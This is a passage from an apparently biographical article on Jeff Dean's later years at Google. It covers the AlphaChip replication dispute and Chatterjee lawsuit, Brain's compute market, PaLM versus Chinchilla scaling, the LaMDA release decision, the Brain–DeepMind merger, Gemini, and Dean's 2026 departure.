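Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager at Google who had worked at Intel, led a team that tested the method's commercial prospects. His account comes from a lawsuit filing, *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (Chatterjee, 2023), and much of it is allegation. He states that in October 2020 he sent Dean results in which simulated annealing beat the new method. Simulated annealing is a decades-old technique that makes random changes and applies a gradually stricter test for keeping them. A joint study the following March found the two methods about equal on most blocks and annealing better on crowded ones. In June 2021 he asked Pichai to have Dean recuse himself, arguing that Dean had "a significant conflict of interest" as an author of the paper.

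The complaint also alleges that the chip-design paper went to *Nature* in November 2020 without Google's usual publication review. That month, Gebru's managers ordered her to withdraw a paper, partly because she had given reviewers too little notice. No court has tested the allegation. If it is true, it is stronger evidence of uneven treatment than the figures on late submissions, because Dean co-authored the chip-design paper and helped to reject Gebru's.

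Eli Collins, a vice president at Google, took Chatterjee's concerns seriously but did not suspect fraud. He wrote that he saw no "cheating", only researchers excited about early results, and called Chatterjee "a skeptical researcher rationally worried" about overselling the method to a business partner. Five months later, Collins gave Chatterjee a written warning for "uncredible claims" of fraud.

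Chatterjee and others then wrote a critical paper, *Stronger Baselines*. In early 2022, a Google committee refused to let them publish it. According to Chatterjee, people who reported to Dean chaired the committee. Google fired him that March, after the group had tried to take the matter to Pichai and Alphabet's board. The company said it had dismissed him "with cause", according to Competition Policy International's *Google Fires Another AI Researcher*.

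Chatterjee sued in May 2022. In July 2023 a California judge, Frederick Chung, tentatively refused to dismiss the case, finding that Chatterjee had adequately supported his claim of retaliation for refusing to take part in an unlawful act, as reported in The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer’s whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023). This appears to be the latest reported ruling, and it did not decide whether the research was fraudulent.

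### Replication and Dean's defence

A group at the University of California, San Diego, ran the main test of the method outside Google. One of its leaders, Andrew Kahng, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and written an admiring commentary on it. His group's first replication, in early 2023, found that human experts usually did better than Google's method. That September, *Nature* warned readers that the paper's performance claims "have been called into question", and Kahng's commentary was retracted the next day, as reported in Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023).

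*Nature* ended its inquiry in September 2024, removing the warning and publishing an addendum with more detail on the method. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean gave their full answer that November in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), which quoted the journal as having found "little that actually needs correcting". They objected that the San Diego group had skipped pre-training, used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, stopped training too early and tested on outdated chip technology. They noted that on one processor design, the program without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what the pre-trained one did in six.

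These were serious objections, and the San Diego group repeated the work. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a study since brought up to date to November 2025, used Google's own pre-trained model, 256 collecting processes, twice the suggested number of training rounds and newer chip technology. They also pointed to Google's 2022 documentation for the code, which reported that training from scratch had matched or beaten the paper's pre-trained results. Their finished layouts needed the following amounts of wire, with the commercial program set at 100 and lower figures better:

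| Design | AlphaChip, best version | Annealing | RePlAce (academic program) | Commercial program | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 115 | 98 | 127 | 100 | 116 |
| BlackParrot | 144 | 125 | 116 | 100 | 112 |
| MemPool | 109 | 112 | 110 | 100 | 105 |

AlphaChip won some of these comparisons but none against the commercial program. Wire length is only one measure of a chip, but Cheng and colleagues concluded that annealing and human experts were still better overall and used far less computing power.

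Dean and his co-authors also cite a blind 2020 internal study of 20 blocks. They wrote that their method beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the remaining blocks tied. But Chatterjee, describing what seems to be the same study, says that eight variants of Google's method shared the 13 wins and that a third of one rival program's runs failed to finish. Licence terms prevent Dean and his co-authors from publishing the comparison, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement.

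Their best argument is that Google uses the layouts. Ten went into one TPU, 15 into the next and 25 into Trillium, and the chip team had good reason to reject inferior layouts on a multi-billion-dollar project. This is good evidence that the method is useful, but it doesn't show how much better the layouts were than those a well-tuned rival program would have produced for the same chips. The *Nature* paper's claim depended on such comparisons.

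The charge of fraud is much weaker than the doubts about performance. Goldie and colleagues quote a Google investigator's record that the whistleblower "did not have evidence to support his suspicion of fraud", but Chatterjee denies having admitted this. Igor Markov, a chip-design specialist and the paper's most persistent outside critic, wrote that errors in "conduct, analysis and reporting" had substantially undermined it (Markov 2023). Dean's side accused him of not disclosing that he had co-written *Stronger Baselines* and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Markov's article in *Communications of the ACM* now carries a notice that the publisher is investigating its content and disclosures.

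In December 2024 the ACM's editor-in-chief invited Dean and his co-authors to submit their technical reply for peer review. Critics had been asking since 2022 for AlphaChip results on public test designs, but Google had still not published them as of 2026.

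## The merger with DeepMind and the move to chief scientist, 2021–2023

During the disputes over published research, several groups at Google were building large models separately. Some Brain teams trained language models, while others in Brain and Google Research worked on multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. DeepMind had projects of both kinds. Each group used its own staff and compute. Dean called the arrangement "just stupid" in his February 2026 interview with Latent Space.

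### The market for compute inside Brain

Compute was also scattered within Brain. David Luan is the best-known critic of this. He joined OpenAI as roughly its thirtieth employee and ran its engineering. He then spent about a year as one of Brain's leaders, leading Google's work on large language models, before starting the AI company Adept in January 2022.

In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, Luan described what Brain called its credit marketplace. Each researcher received credits to buy time on chips, at a price that depended on supply and demand. If 20 researchers held equal credits, each could run an experiment on a twentieth of the chips, but anyone who needed all of them would have to persuade the other 19 to stop work. Luan said that anyone at Google who wanted to train a giant model was in roughly this position.

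Luan thought Google should have picked Noam Shazeer, who had been talking about trillion-parameter models since 2017, and given him half its TPUs. While OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, Luan woke up every day worried that Shazeer would get there first. He thought a research leader should gather people around a few good ideas, move resources to whatever works and close down the rest, but he said "that muscle did not exist" at Google.

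One argument for the market is that it let researchers try ideas that no manager would have chosen. Luan himself described 2012 to 2017 as a period when a few friends could write a paper that changed the world, and the Transformer came out of Google at the end of that period. But the market was suited to many small experiments and worked badly for a single very large one, and very large experiments mattered more and more after 2017.

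Luan was at OpenAI during the race to GPT-3 and saw Google's market only afterwards, so his evidence is incomplete. By April 2022, Google Research had trained a model with three times as many parameters as GPT-3, so the market didn't prevent a large bet, though it probably delayed one.

Oriol Vinyals, who joined Brain in its early years, recalled in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* that when a project ran out of processors at that time, he told Dean, who went to an internal site and changed a number, doubling the project's capacity. Dean answered that exponential growth "eventually catches up with you".

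When Latent Space's interviewer put Luan's argument to him, Dean said he would "somewhat agree". He then talked about the separate efforts in Brain, the rest of Google Research and DeepMind, and didn't return to the credits. The credit market and the training of rival models in two laboratories were different problems, and Google could have solved either problem without solving the other. Dean had more power over the credit market, because it operated in a team he led, although it isn't clear who designed it. DeepMind was outside his authority.

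### PaLM and Chinchilla

In spring 2022, DeepMind and Google Research were working on large language models separately. On 29 March, DeepMind described Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. About a week later, Google Research described PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters.

DeepMind built Chinchilla to test a rule for matching a model's size to the amount of text it is trained on. DeepMind's researchers had trained more than 400 smaller models of various sizes on various amounts of text to find the best way to use a fixed amount of compute. They concluded that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text, and that size and text should grow together, at roughly 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter.

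The compute that a training run needs is approximately

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the network makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out the gradients. PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens, so its budget was

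6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

Chinchilla's rule sets the number of training tokens, D, at 20 times the number of parameters, N, so the formula becomes C ≈ 120 × N². With PaLM's compute budget as C, N is about 145 billion parameters and D is about 2.9 trillion tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
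| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| PaLM's budget under Chinchilla's rule | 145 billion | 2.9 trillion | 20 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

DeepMind's rule implied that Google Research should have trained a model about a quarter of PaLM's size on nearly four times as much text. The smaller model would also have been cheaper to run, since the computation needed for each answer grows with the number of parameters. PaLM scored 69.3 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent, although PaLM's training had used more than four times as much compute.

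The example illustrates the separation but doesn't prove that it harmed Google. PaLM's training took about two months, so the team had settled on the model's size well before DeepMind published, and it isn't clear what the team had heard by then. A single laboratory might have made the same choice, as DeepMind had with Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on only 300 billion tokens.

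### Caution about LaMDA

Google had shown LaMDA, a language model for dialogue, in 2021, but had not released it to the general public when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At a staff meeting in December, an employee asked whether this was a "missed opportunity", and Pichai and Dean both answered. All public accounts of the meeting are based on a CNBC report.

Dean said that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Entrepreneur. But 9to5Google (2022) quotes him as saying that chat "really strikes a need that people seem to have", and he told staff that Google was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products". The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* describes a worry that Google's chatbot would give answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. Gizmodo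 described another worry, that such mistakes would damage people's trust in Google's other products.

Two months later, Google's published demonstration of Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, provided some evidence for this view. The chatbot made a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet's shares fell sharply, as Fortune (2023) reported. A startup could have made the same mistake with far less to lose. Some of the fall may also have come from fear that Google was behind, since Microsoft had just put OpenAI's technology into its own search engine.

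Dean himself made the best argument against Google's caution over LaMDA. In a May 2026 conversation published by The Transcript Desk, he said it was "quite obvious" that developers learn "invaluable lessons" about what works when a model has many users, as Search had shown for years. Because Google held LaMDA back, it didn't start learning those lessons at scale until it launched Bard in March 2023, almost four months after ChatGPT.

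Competition soon made Google less cautious. The Information reported that by mid-2023 a legal review of a new Bard feature could start and finish in a day, and that the team now prepared in a week what might once have taken a quarter. The change startled some staff and energised others. In the Bloomberg report *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, Alba and Love (2023) wrote that workers had also said the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up. If the risks Dean described in December were real, they remained in the spring, when Google had become much more willing to take them. Dean defended the earlier policy in public, but the available accounts don't show how much of it was his own decision.

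### Limits on publishing

In February 2023, according to a Washington Post report that May, Dean told Google's researchers to hold papers back until the company had turned the work into products. Google had previously reviewed papers individually before publication, but the new policy delayed them by default.

ChatGPT uses the Transformer, which Google researchers had published in 2017. The Next Web pointed out that the T in GPT stands for "Transformer". Google had paid for the research, but a rival had used it to build the most successful product. In November 2022, Zoubin Ghahramani, a leader of Brain, said that seeing others get the attention was "a little bit annoying sometimes" (Fortune, 2023).

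But in the same interview, Ghahramani was proud that Google led in publishing research others could build on. Dean had long valued publishing too, as his first retrospective showed. Publishing helps attract researchers, whose careers often depend on it, and lets outsiders test a company's claims, as they did with AlphaChip. The new rule came too late to protect the Transformer, which had been public for more than five years. It could protect only later work, and it would somewhat reduce the openness that had helped Dean build the team.

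### The memo and the name Gemini

Dean told Latent Space that he had written a one-page memo arguing for combining the laboratories' efforts, in which he said "we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources". He proposed that Google put its people and compute into one model that would be multimodal from the start and "good at everything". According to Dean, the memo "worked", and this was the origin of Gemini. Three months later, in the conversation with Vinyals and two other colleagues, he said that the memo was half a page.

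Google has not published the memo, and Dean gave no date for it. He mentioned DeepMind's Chinchilla and Flamingo models among the duplicated efforts, and both became public in spring 2022. Vinyals believes work on Gemini started in early 2023, so Dean probably wrote the memo between those dates. His colleagues didn't contradict the story when he told it in front of them, but that is only weak support, and there seems to be no independent account of the memo.

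The problem Dean says it addressed is much better documented. The Decoder, summarising a report by The Information, wrote that Brain and DeepMind had each wanted to build a competitor to OpenAI's GPT-4. Each project would have needed an enormous amount of compute, so the two had "little choice but to work together", according to a person familiar with the matter. The article reports that Dean was writing code for the joint project. It still describes him as the head of Brain, which suggests that the project was under way before the merger.

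Hassabis later gave the same reason. In an interview covered by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, he said that "even someone like Google didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects, meaning attempts to build one of the most capable models in the world. ChatGPT's success and a shortage of chips both supported Dean's conclusion, so other executives could have reached it without him. His memo may have decided the matter, or it may have stated what several of them already thought.

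According to Google (2024), the Gemini project had the placeholder name "Titan", after Saturn's largest moon, but Dean "wasn't a huge fan" of it. He suggested "Gemini", Latin for "twins", in a comment on a team document, referring to the teams from Brain and DeepMind. Gemini was also the name of the NASA programme that prepared for the Apollo moon landings. Vinyals said he was "immediately sold" because training a huge language model reminded him of launching a rocket.

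### Chief scientist, April 2023

On 20 April 2023, Google announced that it was merging Brain with DeepMind. Pichai set out the new arrangement in a note to staff, which the company published in *Google DeepMind*, by Pichai and Hassabis:

- **Demis Hassabis** became chief executive of Google DeepMind, the merged unit, and took charge of developing Google's most capable AI systems.
- **James Manyika** took over what remained of Google Research, including its work on algorithms, privacy, quantum computing, health, climate and responsible AI.
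- **Jeff Dean** became chief scientist of both organisations and reported to Pichai.

Only Brain, the best-known team in Google Research, left the division, which Dean had run for five years. Brain went to one executive and the rest of the division to another. Ghahramani, who had led Brain according to AI Business' *Google Moves to Consolidate AI Brainpower*, joined the merged unit's research leadership and reported to Koray Kavukcuoglu, a longtime DeepMind researcher. In a separate message to his staff, *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) wrote that Kavukcuoglu would also lead a new scientific board to oversee the unit's research. Dean was one of five people who would choose the board's members.

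Pichai called Dean's new post an "elevated role" in which he would help set the direction of AI research and "head up our most critical and strategic technical projects", starting with a series of multimodal models. Two people familiar with the matter told Alba and Love that Dean was moving out of management and wouldn't oversee large teams.

Both descriptions can be true. Dean had a higher scientific title, reported directly to the chief executive and had a leading part in the company's most important project. But Hassabis and Manyika now had the staff, and with them most of the everyday power to hire, promote and assign work. "Elevated" fairly describes his standing but omits the authority he gave up. It isn't known whether he asked for the change. He may well have preferred it, since he had already been writing code for Gemini and much of his reputation came from building systems himself.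 If his account of the memo is right, he had argued for combining the work, which someone else was then chosen to lead.

The merger also brought together two groups that had been rivals, with an eight-hour time difference between London and California. Dean told the May 2026 audience that this was "never a recipe for easy collaboration", though he thought the teams had handled it well.

### Gemini and Dean's departure

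Google announced Gemini 1.0 in December 2023, in three sizes called Ultra, Pro and Nano. Dean and Vinyals were its co-technical leads. The Decoder's *How Google's Gemini AI model got its name* notes that Ultra, the largest, did slightly better than GPT-4 on many benchmarks. Google held back Ultra's release until early 2024. The joint project had produced a competitive model within months of the merger, but Google was still catching up with OpenAI, whose GPT-4 had by then been available for most of a year.

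Dean continued to defend the decision for the reasons he says he gave in the memo. In July 2024 he told Fortune (2024) that the combined teams had "a better set of ideas to build on" and could "pool the compute" for one large effort. Investors later seemed to agree that Google had recovered. Lichtenberg reported that Alphabet's shares had risen about 65 percent by the end of 2025 and credited the rise to Gemini 3 and a popular image generator. The rise is evidence that Google's AI products improved after the merger, but many other things affect a share price, and nobody can say how well the two laboratories would have done separately.

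The recovery did not give Google a lasting lead. By August 2026, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule while OpenAI and Anthropic had released powerful new models, according to *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026). Several leading researchers had also left for competitors.

On 5 August 2026, Google announced that Dean was leaving after 27 years. He was founding Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that also commits itself to a public purpose. Pichai wrote in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which he co-wrote with Hassabis, that the new company aimed to speed up discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering. Google would be a founding investor, provide cloud computing and collaborate with the company on research into machine learning systems.

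Pichai's memo named only one founder besides Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, who had written MapReduce with him. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* that the new company's website listed four: Dean, Ghemawat, Vinyals and Quoc Le, who had been Brain's first intern. Dean and Vinyals were Gemini's original technical leads, so Google lost both on the same day.

Dean told The New York Times that the new company, Discovery Loop, "might make decisions that are not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests", a remark repeated in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Such decisions would be harder to make at a public company like Google. Discovery Loop had no staff or office yet, and its founders had come up with the idea only weeks before. At the same time as Dean's move, Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind. He became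 the unit's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, while Kavukcuoglu took over the unit and the development of Gemini. A Google spokesperson told Axios that Dean's and Hassabis's moves were not connected.
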